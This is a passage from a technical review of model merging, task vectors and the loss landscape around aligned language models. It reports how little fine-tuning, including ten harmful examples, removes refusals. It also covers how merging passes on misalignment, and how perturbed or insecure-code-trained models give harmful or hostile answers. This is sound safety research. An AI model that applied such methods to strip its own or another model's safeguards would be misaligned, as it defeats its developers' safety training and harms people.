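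*Task Addition and Weight Disentanglement in Closed-Vocabulary Models* (Hazimeh, Favero and Frossard, 2024) found low errors around the starting point in image classifiers with several other kinds of pre-training, and concluded that disentanglement is a general result of pre-training. This conclusion warrants some caution. Any smooth model changes little when its weights barely move, so a low error close to the start is partly guaranteed. The best scaling factors were between 0 and 0.15, and for one model the best was 0. Adding the vectors gained at most two or three points over training only a final classification layer for each task. How pre-training produces disentanglement was still an open question in *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025).

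### Linearised models and perpendicular updates

One way to get closer to the ideal is to replace the network by its first-order approximation around the starting weights,

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\ \theta_0+\tau) = f(x;\theta_0) + \tau\cdot\nabla f(x;\theta_0),$$

and to fine-tune that instead. In an ordinary network, adding two vectors produces second-order terms such as $\tau_1^\top H\,\tau_2$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output. Such a term depends on both vectors at once, so neither fine-tune could have revealed it alone. In the linearised model these terms are absent, and the effects of the two vectors simply add.

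Each vector still has its own effect on inputs outside its task. Fine-tuning on examples $x_i$ changes the linearised model's output on $x$ by $\sum_i \beta_i\,k(x_i,x)$, where $k$ is the tangent kernel of the previous section and the $\beta_i$ are numbers set by training. Outputs outside the task stay the same only if this sum is zero there. Linearity does not guarantee that, since the three-weight model of the last section is linear and fine-tuning it still changes its output on other inputs.

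A kernel can be broken down into basic patterns over the inputs, called eigenfunctions, from which the model builds everything it learns. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues prove that task arithmetic works if each task uses only patterns that are zero outside its own inputs. A CLIP model trained on satellite images did use patterns that were much stronger on satellite images than on photographs of cars.

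Linearised fine-tuning improved the results of both adding and subtracting vectors. In the smallest CLIP model tested, it raised average accuracy after adding eight vectors from 71.4% to 76.5%. Subtracting a vector reduced accuracy on the unwanted task to 10.9%, compared with 24.0% with standard fine-tuning, for about the same accuracy on a control task. The gains were smaller in larger models, which are already more disentangled.

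In the same experiments, applying the vectors from ordinary fine-tuning to the linearised model reduced accuracy after addition to 57.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP therefore depends on effects that the linear approximation leaves out, and first-order accounts of fine-tuning in general may also miss such effects.

Work from 2026 tries to enforce disentanglement without the cost of linearising. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, add a penalty to the fine-tuning loss,

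$$\lambda\sum_l \big\|\Delta W_l^\top\Delta W_l - I\big\|^2,$$

which pushes the columns of each layer's weight change $\Delta W_l$ to be perpendicular to one another and of length 1. They argue that this also tends to make the vectors of different tasks perpendicular, and heat maps of the cosines bear them out. In the largest CLIP model, accuracy after adding eight vectors rose from 84.1% to 88.2%. Subtraction improved less, with accuracy on the unwanted task falling from 18.1% to 16.3%.

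Liu and colleagues also report that the merged model kept 100.1% of the specialists' accuracy, up from 89.2%, and read this as near-ideal disentanglement. A good part of this improvement in relative accuracy comes from weaker specialists. The merged model scores 88.2%, which implies that its specialists average only about 88%, whereas the same arithmetic puts ordinary specialists at about 94%. In the smallest model, the implied drop is from roughly 91% to 78%. The gain in absolute accuracy is real, but the penalty seems to make the fine-tunes more compatible by reducing how much each one learns.

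The proof has gaps that matter for spillover. It assumes that the model is linearised and that the gradient at a typical task input points along the task's vector. It also focuses on inputs that belong to one of the merged tasks (the upper line of the definition), but a developer worried about emergent misalignment needs a result for inputs outside those tasks (the lower line).

Adding one task vector can change a model's outputs on another task even when the two vectors are perpendicular. In a linearised model, vector 2 does not change the outputs on task 1 if $\tau_2\cdot\nabla f(x) = 0$ for every input $x$ of task 1. Gradient descent makes $\tau_1$ a weighted sum of the gradients at those inputs, so $\tau_1\cdot\tau_2 = 0$ means only that vector 2's weighted effects on task 1's outputs sum to zero. Vector 2 could still raise some of those outputs and lower others.

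### Sign conflicts, TIES and random dropping

Merging combines the weights of several fine-tuned models into one. People do it because it takes far less compute than training one model on all the tasks. Simple averaging works surprisingly often, mainly because models fine-tuned from the same starting model tend to stay within a connected region of low loss. When averaging fails, the usual suspected cause is interference between the weight changes.

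*TIES-Merging* (2023) identified two sources of it. Fine-tuning makes many small changes that contribute little except noise, and different fine-tunes push the same weight in opposite directions, so that averaging cancels both. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) sets out the remedy in formulas. TIES proceeds as follows:

1. In each task vector, set the smallest changes to zero, which leaves a trimmed vector $\hat\tau_i$.
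2. For each weight $p$, add up the trimmed changes of all models and take the sign of the total, $\gamma^p = \operatorname{sgn}\big(\sum_i \hat\tau_i^p\big)$.
3. Average only the changes that have this sign, then multiply by a scaling factor $\lambda$ and add the result to the starting weight.

Suppose that three fine-tunes change one weight by +0.30, −0.20 and −0.02. A plain average gives about +0.03, which is a poor fit for all three. TIES trims the −0.02, adds the other two to get +0.10, and keeps only the +0.30 because its sign matches the total. Since the sign depends on the size of the changes, one large change can override two smaller ones of the opposite sign.

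*TIES-Merging* found that the procedure improved merged models across a range of settings. But two unrelated vectors would typically disagree in sign on about half of their entries, so this result doesn't show that conflicting signs are a symptom of conflicting tasks. Entries with opposite signs contribute the negative terms of the inner product, and two vectors can be perpendicular because these terms balance the positive ones.

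A second approach removes weight changes at random. *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DARE, which sets each weight change to zero with probability $p$ and multiplies the remaining changes by $1/(1-p)$. Yu and colleagues found that they could drop 90% or even 99% of the changes in fine-tuned language models without losing the new abilities, and that larger models could lose a larger share. The individual changes were small, typically within 0.002. Yu and colleagues then merged models after applying DARE, and one merged model ranked first among models with 7 billion parameters on a public leaderboard.

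DARE works because rescaling keeps the average effect the same. It keeps a change $\delta$ with probability $1-p$ and rescales it to $\delta/(1-p)$, so the expected value is still $\delta$. The effect on any output is a sum over very many weights, so the random errors largely cancel. When $p = 0.9$, two models both keep their change to a given weight only 1% of the time, so merging them rarely combines two changes to the same weight.

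To first order, the thinned vector changes the answer to every prompt by the same expected amount as the full vector, including prompts unrelated to the task. Dropping 90% of a fine-tune's changes should therefore not be expected to reduce its spillover. Thinning can, however, make the cosine between two vectors much smaller while leaving behaviour nearly unchanged. If each vector is thinned independently with $p = 0.9$, their inner product keeps its expected value but each vector becomes about 3.2 times as long, so the cosine falls about tenfold.

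### Measuring interaction on a grid of merges

Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, measured interference through what merged models output. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B with rank-16 LoRA adapters on 3,000 examples each of mathematics, code, general instructions and safe responses to risky requests, with three random seeds per task. They rescaled all the vectors to the same length, so that a pair could not look harmless merely because it had moved less. For each pair they built models with weights

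$$\theta_0 + \alpha\Delta_a + \beta\Delta_b, \qquad \alpha,\beta \in \{0,\ 0.2,\ 0.4,\ \dots,\ 1.2\},$$

which form a grid of 7 by 7. The 13 points along the two edges with $\alpha = 0$ or $\beta = 0$ contain at most one of the vectors, and the other 36 contain both.

The edges supply a prediction for the interior. Let $\ell_{\alpha,\beta}$ be the model's scores for each possible next word. If the two vectors acted independently, the scores of the merged model would be

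$$\ell_{\text{add}} = \ell_{\alpha,0} + \ell_{0,\beta} - \ell_{0,0}.$$

If the code vector alone raises a word's score by 2 and the safety vector alone raises it by 1, the two together should raise it by 3. This prediction uses the scores observed at $\alpha$ and at $\beta$, so it already accounts for each vector's own nonlinear effects, and any remaining error comes from the interaction between the two. Zhu and colleagues converted the predicted and actual scores of the merged model into probabilities and measured the gap with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. They averaged this gap over prompts and grid points, then divided it by the average divergence between the merged model and the starting model. The result is the interaction ratio $R$, which measures the unexplained change relative to the total change.

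The main comparison subtracts the ratio for the code and maths pair from the ratio for the code and safety pair. Both pairs contain the same code adapter, so the difference reflects the adapter it is paired with. The table gives this difference in percentage points for three sizes of Qwen2.5.

| Prompts | 0.5B | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | +6.2 | +6.0 | +9.5 |
| General instructions | +5.3 | +7.6 | +10.6 |
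| Safety | +5.5 | +2.0 | +3.9 |
| Maths | +0.5 | +0.1 | +2.0 |

At 1.5B parameters, the pair that includes safety interacts about 6 points more on code prompts than the pair that includes maths, but no more on maths prompts. The contrast on code and instruction prompts also held in Llama-3.1-8B and when the team trained all the weights of the smallest model. Because interference between two task vectors depends on the prompt, no single number describes it.

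The zero for maths hides a difference in the interaction itself, which was about 2.4 times larger for the safety pair on maths prompts. The total change was larger by roughly the same factor, so the ratio did not show the difference. Zhu and colleagues also found a small contrast of 1.9 points when they looked beyond the first word of the answer, using reference solutions to public maths problems.

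The team tried static summaries of the weights, such as cosines, rates of sign conflict and overlap between the directions that each fine-tune used, but these failed to predict how unseen pairs would interact. They did better with a cruder forecast of which pairs would interact strongly and which weakly, made before training adapters for summarising and translation. All eight comparisons came out as predicted when averaged over all types of prompt, but only four did on code prompts alone and three on maths prompts. The design also allowed only twelve ways of assigning the labels, so a perfect score could have arisen by chance one time in twelve.

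For comparison, the ratio was 0.1–0.5% for a random vector paired with the code vector, 2.5% for code with maths and 8.5% for code with safety. It was highest, at 9.3%, for two code fine-tunes that differed only in their random seed. This is partly because adding two similar vectors moves the weights about twice as far in one direction as adding either alone.

The most practical finding is that the contrast depends on the wording around the prompt. On 60 public programming problems presented without a template, the contrast was 6.9 points. It fell to 0.3 when Zhu and colleagues put the same problems into the Alpaca template, the standard frame of instruction and response in which the adapters had learned their tasks. Qwen's own chat template, which the adapters had never seen, raised the contrast to 12.5 points, although the researchers had expected it to lower the contrast too.

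The interaction persisted under the training template. A companion study, *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (Zhu, 2026), traced the fall in the ratio to its denominator. Each adapter changes the output much more on its own inside a familiar template, so the same interaction looks small by comparison. In two other wordings of the training format, the adapters' individual effects were larger by a factor of 11 to 35. With six merged tasks rather than two, the template increased the ratio. The wolf-loving student that Nief and colleagues trained was similarly sensitive to its system prompt.

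Testing a merged model only in the format of its training data could therefore miss interference that remains. Zhu and colleagues recommend testing on unwrapped prompts like those the model will receive in use, and comparing each pair with a matched control. Reporting the numerator and denominator separately would also help. The two benchmarks that run the generated code were inconclusive. One gave a contrast of 4.1 points, with an interval from −2.4 to 12.6, and the other gave roughly zero.

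A low interaction ratio also does not guarantee a good merge. Zhu erased the interaction term entirely from the activations of merges whose performance had collapsed, but this repaired none of them. In these cases, the merging method that best preserved behaviour also had the highest measured interference. Zhu concludes that the separate displacements themselves cause the damage. In terms of the definition above, each vector's effects outside its own task can matter more than how the vectors combine.

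### What merging does to safety

Hammoud and colleagues found in *One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (2024) that popular merging methods pass on misalignment along with expertise. The arithmetic suggests that the amount passed on should depend on how the models are combined. Adding the full vectors of four fine-tunes keeps any harmful one at full strength, while averaging the four models reduces each vector, and to first order its effect, to a quarter.

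Averaging dilutes good behaviour in the same way. If only one of several models has learned to refuse harmful requests, the average contains only a fraction of the weight change behind those refusals. In *ACLArena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show how much such dilution can weaken another learned skill. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base in four stages, on maths, web search, online customer service and instruction following, each stage starting from the last. Two of the four checkpoints had been through the customer-service stage, so an equal average of all four and the base model contained 40% of that stage's weight change. This average solved 11.1% of the retail tasks, compared with 34.0% for the checkpoint at the end of that stage. Giving one checkpoint more weight generally improved its own skill but weakened others. Wang and colleagues did not test refusals, but averaging shrinks the weight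 changes behind them by the same arithmetic.

Starting from a chat model that already refuses avoids this problem, because the change that taught refusal is part of the shared starting point. Merging could still weaken refusals in another way. Suppose that each fine-tune's vector is $u + v_i$, where $u$ is common to all of them and the $v_i$ are perpendicular to each other and equally long. The average of $k$ such vectors is $u$ plus a vector $\sqrt k$ times shorter than a single $v_i$. Averaging therefore preserves what the fine-tunes share while shrinking their differences. The shared component in the Llama-2 toxicity experiment suggests that even fine-tunes on unrelated subjects have something in common. If that common part weakens refusals, as training on harmless instructions did in the experiments of Qi and colleagues, then merging several harmless fine-tunes would not reduce the damage.

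The grid experiments give only indirect evidence about safety, because Zhu and colleagues did not measure whether merged models comply with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones. They warn that including a safety-trained adapter does not guarantee that a merged model will refuse harmful requests or answer harmless ones. The safety adapter also interacted with the code adapter more than the maths adapter did, so its contribution to a merge is less independent of the other adapters than one might hope. Merging can also repair a damaged model, by mixing a safe model's weights back into it.

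### Cosines between successive checkpoints

Claims about whether two fine-tunes share something are usually based on the cosine between their weight changes, which is easy to misread when one fine-tune starts from another. Wang and colleagues subtracted the base model's weights from those of each of their four checkpoints. The resulting vectors for customer service and instruction following had a cosine of 0.98, which could be misread as strong evidence that the two tasks require nearly the same change.

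It is evidence of no such thing, as Wang and colleagues point out. The instruction-following stage started from the customer-service checkpoint, so its vector contains the whole of the earlier one. If the earlier vector is $a$ and the new stage adds a perpendicular step $b$, then

$$\cos(a,\ a+b) = \frac{\|a\|}{\sqrt{\|a\|^2+\|b\|^2}}.$$

If a model's weights move in two unrelated steps of equal length, the cosine between the first step and the total change is about 0.71. If the last stage added a perpendicular step about a fifth as long as the total change before it, the cosine between the totals before and after that stage would be 0.98. When the team isolated the change that reinforcement learning made within each stage, no cosine between stages exceeded 0.004 in absolute value.

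In a space of 8 billion dimensions, random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.00001, so a cosine of 0.004 would still be hundreds of times larger than expected by chance.

The isolated changes also leave out much of the training. The search and customer-service stages began with supervised training on worked examples, which typically moved the weights three to seven times as far as reinforcement learning did. The supervised training probably caused more of the interference too. Wang and colleagues had every checkpoint predict the words of the same solutions, written by the maths checkpoint, and measured how often each agreed with the maths checkpoint's choices where that checkpoint had been unsure. Agreement fell from 73.8% to 67.2% during the supervised part of the customer-service stage and did not change during the reinforcement learning that followed. Over the whole stage,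 the model's score on a maths competition fell from 23.3% to 6.0%.

A fairer comparison measures each weight change from the start of its own training. Wang and colleagues did this for two supervised training runs on the same data mixture, one starting from the base model and the other from the final checkpoint. The two weight changes had a cosine similarity of 0.77, compared with 0.05 for supervised training on unrelated tasks.

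## The loss landscape around a trained model

Averaging the weights of two fine-tuned models produces a good model only if the loss is also low halfway between them. The loss landscape is the surface whose height at each point in weight space is the loss there, so good models sit in its low places. Researchers can draw the same kind of surface for any behaviour they can score, such as how often a model complies with harmful requests. The surface shows how far the weights can move, and in which directions, before that behaviour changes.

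### Straight lines between models

Two models are linearly mode connected if the error stays low all the way along the straight line between them. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measured this with an error barrier,

$$\max_{0\le\alpha\le1} E\big(\alpha\theta_1+(1-\alpha)\theta_2\big)\;-\;\tfrac12\big(E(\theta_1)+E(\theta_2)\big),$$

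where $E$ is the share of answers a model gets wrong. If two models each make 8% errors and the worst model on the line between them makes 30%, the barrier is 22 percentage points. Where there is no barrier, averaging the two models costs nothing, as *Model Merging* (2026) notes.

Frankle and colleagues made two copies of an image classifier at different points in its training, then finished training each copy with the data in a different random order. When they made the copies at the very start, the model halfway between the two trained copies in weight space was usually no better than guessing. This barrier of high error disappeared when they made the copies later, after 3% of training for the small network ResNet-20 and 20% for the larger ResNet-50. Giving the later copies a full-length training run did not bring the barrier back, so the shorter remaining training time does not explain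 the result. Something in early training determines which connected low-loss region the network ends up in.

Fine-tuning starts long after that point, so we should expect different fine-tunes of one starting model to be connected as well. In 2020, Neyshabur and colleagues found no barrier between models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights, but did find one between models trained from separate random starts. In 2023, Gueta and colleagues found that fine-tuned language models cluster in a region of weight space, and that points between them tend to perform about as well as the models themselves.

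These results concern performance on a task, and much of a model's behaviour can change without affecting that performance. For example, a model could go from friendly to hostile while staying in a region where it writes code well, because the loss on code does not depend on what it says about enslaving humans.

A related finding is that fine-tuning can succeed with very few adjustable numbers. Suppose we pick $k$ random directions in weight space, collect them as the columns of a matrix $P$, and train only the $k$ numbers $z$ in

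$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz.$$

A task's intrinsic dimension is the smallest $k$ that gets close to full fine-tuning's performance, usually 90% of it. Aghajanyan and colleagues reported in 2021 that it can be as low as a few hundred for a pre-trained language model, a result that helped inspire LoRA.

The $k$ directions here are random, and almost any other random set would have worked as well. Low intrinsic dimension therefore shows that there are many good solutions near the starting model, not that each task has a few special directions of its own. With so many solutions available, the training examples do little to determine which one the model ends up at, and some may change behaviour outside the task much more than others.

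### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, tested how far they could move a chat model's weights in a random direction before it stopped refusing harmful requests. They drew a random direction and rescaled it in each layer to have the same norm as that layer's weights. They then added $\alpha$ times this direction to the weights, with $\alpha$ ranging from −0.5 to 0.5. At $\alpha = 0.1$, each layer's weights move by a tenth of their norm. They gave each perturbed model 80 requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions, and counted the replies that contained no refusal phrase.

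Peng and colleagues tested four models from the Llama, Mistral and Vicuna families. In all four, the compliance rate stayed nearly constant within some distance of the original weights, then jumped almost like a step farther out. They called the flat region a safety basin and found that it was wider in the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 than in the 7-billion one.

Near the edge of the basin, the perturbed Llama-2-7b-Chat lost safety and capability differently depending on the direction of the perturbation. In the sample outputs at $\alpha = -0.25$, it still correctly calculated that a startup had spent $12,000 over two years, but it also began to give guidelines for creating computer viruses. At $\alpha = 0.25$ it refused the virus request but gave a confused answer about the startup. At ±0.5 it produced only fragments of text. The test counts these fragments as compliance because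 they contain no refusal phrase, so the outermost part of the "unsafe" region reflects a broken model. This scoring problem doesn't account for the whole effect, because the model remained fluent up to about $\alpha = 0.4$ and the basin also appeared when a separate safety classifier did the scoring.

The shape of the basin depends on the prompt as well as the weights. Peng and colleagues summarise this shape in a score called VISAGE, roughly 100 minus the compliance rate averaged over all the perturbations. When they removed the system prompt from an early version of Mistral-7B-Instruct, its score fell from 74 to 21, although the weights at the centre of the basin were the same.

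Random directions are a poor guide to what training does, because training paths occupy so few dimensions that a random direction is nearly perpendicular to all of them. When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on ten harmful examples, its compliance rate on the full set of 520 requests rose from 0.2% to 85.2%. With 100 examples it reached 95.4%. They saved the weights after each of the five passes over the 100 examples and found that each pass had moved the model farther towards the edge of the basin and finally out of it. To see this, they had to plot the weights along the line from the starting model to the finished one.

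They also suggest that VISAGE can predict how well a model's safety will survive fine-tuning. Llama-2-7b-Chat scored 85 and Vicuna-7B-v1.5 scored 73, and Llama was safer after the same fine-tuning. But this compares only two models, and fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was enough to push both above 85% compliance.

*AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines particular directions instead of random ones. It defines the alignment direction as the weights of an aligned chat model minus those of its unaligned base model. Llama 2 stayed safe over a wide range along this direction, but a short move in the direction of a harmful fine-tune made it unsafe. The paper calls this safe region a narrow safety basin. The basin is also limited along the alignment direction, because subtracting the full difference from the chat model gives the unaligned base model.

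Yang and colleagues also found that harmful fine-tunes were almost perpendicular to the alignment direction, with an average cosine of about 0.0006, and concluded that the danger comes from perpendicular directions in general.

Peng and colleagues found that models remain safe when their weights are moved in random directions, which are also perpendicular to the alignment direction. Being perpendicular is therefore not a sign of danger by itself, and something more specific must make a harmful fine-tune dangerous.

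### Basins, cliffs and what lies between

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, extended this work from safety to other abilities. They added random noise to every weight of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested it on harmful requests, school mathematics, general knowledge and programming. The safety score did not change until the noise reached a typical size of 0.001 per weight, and the mathematics and general knowledge scores held steady up to 0.0015. The programming score fell more gradually, from 88% without noise to 45% at 0.005 and zero at 0.006. Larger models had wider basins.

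Peng and colleagues had found that abilities change gradually, without a basin. Chen and colleagues attributed the disagreement to scoring. Scoring the probability of the right answer gives a smooth curve, while scoring only whether the written answer is right gives a flat floor with steep sides. Part of the flatness comes from the test, because a model that always writes its most probable word will keep giving the same answer until another word becomes more probable, even if the probabilities have been shifting.

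However, there seems to be more to the basin than this. When Chen and colleagues asked noisy copies of the model for a plan to hack a government database, the noise changed the wording of the replies, but the copies still refused.

Chen and colleagues searched for the direction that damaged the model fastest and found that, unlike in random directions, a very short move along it destroyed every ability they tested. Fine-tuning directions fall between these two cases. The direction from Qwen2.5-7B to its official long-context version behaved much like a random one. The direction of a fine-tune on Alpaca had a narrower basin, and ten steps of training on AdvBench quickly destroyed safety while leaving the other abilities intact.

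The distances show how much the direction matters:

| Movement of Qwen2.5-7B | Distance in weight space |
|---|---|
| Radius of the basin in random directions | 251 |
| To the official long-context version | 152 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, higher learning rate | 3.14 |
| Fine-tuning on AdvBench | 0.071 |
| Radius within which the theorem gives a guarantee | 0.01 |

The AdvBench fine-tune moved the weights by about 1/3,500 of the random basin's radius, so staying well within that radius does not guarantee that a fine-tune is safe.

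The theorem behind the last row concerns a model with noise added to its weights. Let $S(\theta)$ be any score between 0 and 1, and let $G(\theta)$ be its average when every weight receives independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. Then

$$|G(\theta_1)-G(\theta_0)| \;\le\; \frac{\|\theta_1-\theta_0\|}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}.$$

This is because the noise distributions around two nearby points overlap almost completely, so averages over them cannot differ much. With $\sigma = 0.003$, moving the weights by 0.001 can lower the average score by at most 0.13. For the AdvBench distance of 0.071, the limit is 9.4, which is uninformative because the score cannot fall by more than 1.

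This guarantee holds for every possible fine-tune, but only over distances shorter than any that Chen and colleagues measured. It also applies only to the noisy model, while people normally run the model without noise. The inequality holds for any bounded score of any set of numbers, so the only finding specific to language models is that they still work with so much noise.

Chen and colleagues also conjecture that well-intentioned fine-tuning should do no more harm than random noise, because it aims to improve the model. Their measurements count against this for moves of equal length. In a small GPT-2 model, noise of one size raised the loss on the original kind of text from 3.05 to 3.29. Fine-tuning on ordinary web text moved the weights only a hundredth as far but raised the loss to 6.26. Noise may still be useful for ranking models. A model that the team pre-trained with noise in its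 weights had a wider basin and forgot less. Its loss rose by 0.40 after fine-tuning on Alpaca, compared with 0.55 for a normally trained model.

They also offer an explanation of emergent misalignment. They computed the gradients of Qwen2.5-7B on the insecure-code data and on the similar-looking secure-code control, then moved the weights along each. General knowledge held up equally well in both directions, but safety on AdvBench collapsed much sooner in the insecure direction. However, AdvBench measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, and the original insecure-code model still refused a request for a napalm recipe. The experiment helps explain how such training could weaken refusals, but not why the model volunteers hostile answers to harmless questions.

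### Curvature

Basins and cliffs can exist around the same model because the landscape curves much more sharply in some directions than in others. Near the bottom of a valley, a step of length $s$ in a direction with curvature $c$ raises the loss by about

$$\tfrac12\,c\,s^2.$$

A step of 0.1 along a direction with curvature 100 raises the loss by 0.5. The same step along one with curvature 0.01 raises it by 0.00005, ten thousand times less.

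Suppose that a model has a billion weights, that ten directions have curvature 100, and that all the others are flat. On average, only one part in 100 million of a random step's squared length lies in those ten directions, so a random step of length 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.000000005. To raise the loss as much as a step of 0.1 along one of the sharp directions, a random step would need a length of 1,000. If safety depends on a small number of sharp directions, we should therefore expect the safety basin to be enormous in random directions.

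The usual measure of curvature for a language model is the Fisher information matrix,

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\big[\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\;\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)^\top\big],$$

where $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is an answer drawn from the model itself. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the number $v^\top F v$ is the average squared rate at which the log-probabilities of the answers change as the weights move along $v$. The matrix also gives an estimate of how far a weight change $\Delta$ moves the model's answers as a whole:

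$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}\,\|\,p_{\theta_0+\Delta}\big) \approx \tfrac12\,\Delta^\top F\,\Delta.$$

The left side is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero when the weights have not moved and can never be negative, so it has no first-order term. The probability of a particular hostile answer can still rise in proportion to the step size, as in the first-order formula.

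The eigenvectors of $F$ are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along its eigenvector. $F$ depends on which prompts go into the average, so harmful requests and requests for poems give different matrices. Researchers can use any such matrix to measure the curvature along chosen directions, such as those tied to a model's persona. The tangent-space overlap of Awasthi and colleagues has the same form, since it also averages squared changes in the output. For a model with 14 billion weights, the full matrix would have about $2\times10^{20}$ entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

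### How a path can bend towards sensitive directions

If only a few directions matter for safety, a fine-tune on an unrelated subject ought to miss them. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that it may miss them at first and then curve towards them. Their theory covers one "skill" at a time, such as refusing harmful requests, and assumes that the starting model is already perfect at it. Let $F$ be the Fisher matrix for the skill, let $P$ be the projection onto its few sharpest directions, and let $g$ be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start. The Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

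1. Low-rank sensitivity: a few directions have high curvature, and all the others together have very little.
2. Initial orthogonality: the fine-tuning gradient is almost perpendicular to the sharp directions, so that $\|Pg\|$ is close to zero.
3. Curvature coupling: as training proceeds, the gradient turns towards the sharp directions at a rate of at least $\gamma$, or $\|F^{1/2}PHg\| \ge \gamma$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss.

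If training follows the gradient downhill in a smooth path, then after a short time $t$ the weights have moved by

$$\theta(t)-\theta_0 \approx -t\,g + \tfrac{t^2}{2}\,Hg.$$

The first term has almost no part in the sharp directions. The second does, because of the coupling, and it grows with the square of time. Damage grows with the square of the distance moved in the sharp directions, and the square of a square is a fourth power. This gives a lower bound whose leading term is

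$$\tfrac18\,\gamma^2t^4.$$

Doubling the training time multiplies this term by 16.

A model with two weights shows how fine-tuning can damage safety even when the first gradient does not affect it. Let the fine-tuning loss be $-u + uv$, with both weights starting at zero, and let safety depend only on $v$, with curvature 100. The gradient at the start is $(-1, 0)$, so training begins by raising $u$ without changing $v$. Once $u$ is positive, lowering $v$ also reduces the loss, so $v$ begins to fall. At $t = 0.1$, $v$ is about −0.005 and the damage is ½ × 100 × 0.005², or 0.00125. At $t = 0.2$, $v$ is about −0.02 and the damage is 0.02, sixteen times as much. Checking only the first gradient would miss this damage. For the same reason, Springer and colleagues argue that defences which remove the sensitive part of an update can fail if they identify the sensitive directions only once, at the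 start.

### What the theory assumes and what has evidence

The mechanism is sound, but the proof does not show that it makes damage inevitable. The bound is a term in $t^4$ minus a correction that can be as large as a constant times $t^3$. For short times $t^3$ is larger than $t^4$ (ten times larger at $t = 0.1$), so the correction could cancel the whole guarantee in the early period to which the theorem applies. This problem does not arise in the two-weight model because its damage is exactly quadratic in $v$, which is not true of real models. When Springer and colleagues allow the sharp directions to rotate during training, they also need the coupling to be stronger than the effect of the rotation.

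Assuming a perfect starting model also makes any change in the probabilities of the model's answers count as damage, even if the model only rewords a refusal. The noisy Qwen models of Chen and colleagues would have lost "utility" by this definition, although they kept refusing and only changed the wording.

Springer and colleagues measured only the first of the condition's three parts. They took 100 safe answers from a public dataset, computed the gradients separately for each weight matrix, and compressed each gradient to 4,096 numbers by random projection. A few eigenvalues of the resulting Fisher matrices were much larger than the rest, as the theory requires. But if each answer contributes one gradient, a matrix built from 100 answers can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues out of 4,096 for any model. The steep decline among those 100 eigenvalues is therefore better evidence than the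 low rank.

They did not measure the initial angle, the coupling or the growth with time. The initial angle is open to doubt for insecure code, where Nadaf found that the first training step already pointed towards misaligned answers thousands of times more than chance would predict. Nadaf's direction is not the same as the sharp directions of a Fisher matrix, but if a similar overlap exists there, damage would at first grow with the square of time. Saving the weights at regular intervals and plotting damage against time on logarithmic scales would help to tell the two cases apart, since the slope would be near 2 with the overlap and near 4 without it. A sudden drop in the refusal rate would not show which case holds, because a test that only counts refusals can make almost any smooth decline look like a step.

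### The overlap score

Springer and colleagues did test whether the Fisher matrix can pick out harmful fine-tunes. For each weight matrix, they compressed the weight change in the same way as the gradients, giving a vector $d$, and computed the overlap score

$$\mathrm{OS} = d^\top F\,d.$$

This is twice the damage estimated with the quadratic formula. Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B were fine-tuned on seven datasets, with LoRA and by training all the weights. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated the harmfulness of their answers to 520 AdvBench requests on a scale from 1 to 5.

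| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, all weights | Llama, all weights | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| 100 maths problems | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| 100 selected Alpaca examples | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
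| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

Two of the LoRA runs on Llama did not change harmfulness, although Springer and colleagues say that every fine-tune increased it. But fine-tuning Qwen on harmless maths problems made it almost as harmful as some of the bad data did.

When all the weights were trained, the overlap score worked fairly well. Bad financial and medical advice scored about as high as the openly harmful examples, and the benign datasets scored much lower. The maths problems fit this pattern less well for Qwen. They belong to the benign group, which had low overlap, but training on them raised harmfulness to 3.42. The score also grows with the square of the update's length, so a longer update will tend to score higher even if it points in no special direction.

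The clearest exception was the set of 100 selected Alpaca examples. Earlier researchers had picked these from ordinary instructions because their gradients resembled those of harmful data. The examples raised harmfulness to about 3.7 in both models, yet their overlap score did not clearly stand out from the benign sets' scores. Springer and colleagues suggest that the random projection was too noisy or that the examples were too varied. This was arguably the most important test, because the selected Alpaca examples look harmless, whereas a person reading the medical or financial data could see that the advice was bad.

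Springer and colleagues present the score as a way to assess risk in advance, using only the dataset and the Fisher matrix. But the formula requires the finished weight change, so someone has to run the fine-tuning first. The score could still flag a suspicious model before anyone tests its behaviour.

Under LoRA, the score showed no clear relationship with harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suspect that LoRA introduces strong new directions that the starting model's Fisher matrix does not capture, or that it makes the path's bending matter more. They tested neither idea, and testing the second would require second derivatives that still take too much compute to calculate. The score's failure under LoRA matters because much of the evidence on narrow fine-tuning comes from LoRA.

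## Directions that different harmful fine-tunes share

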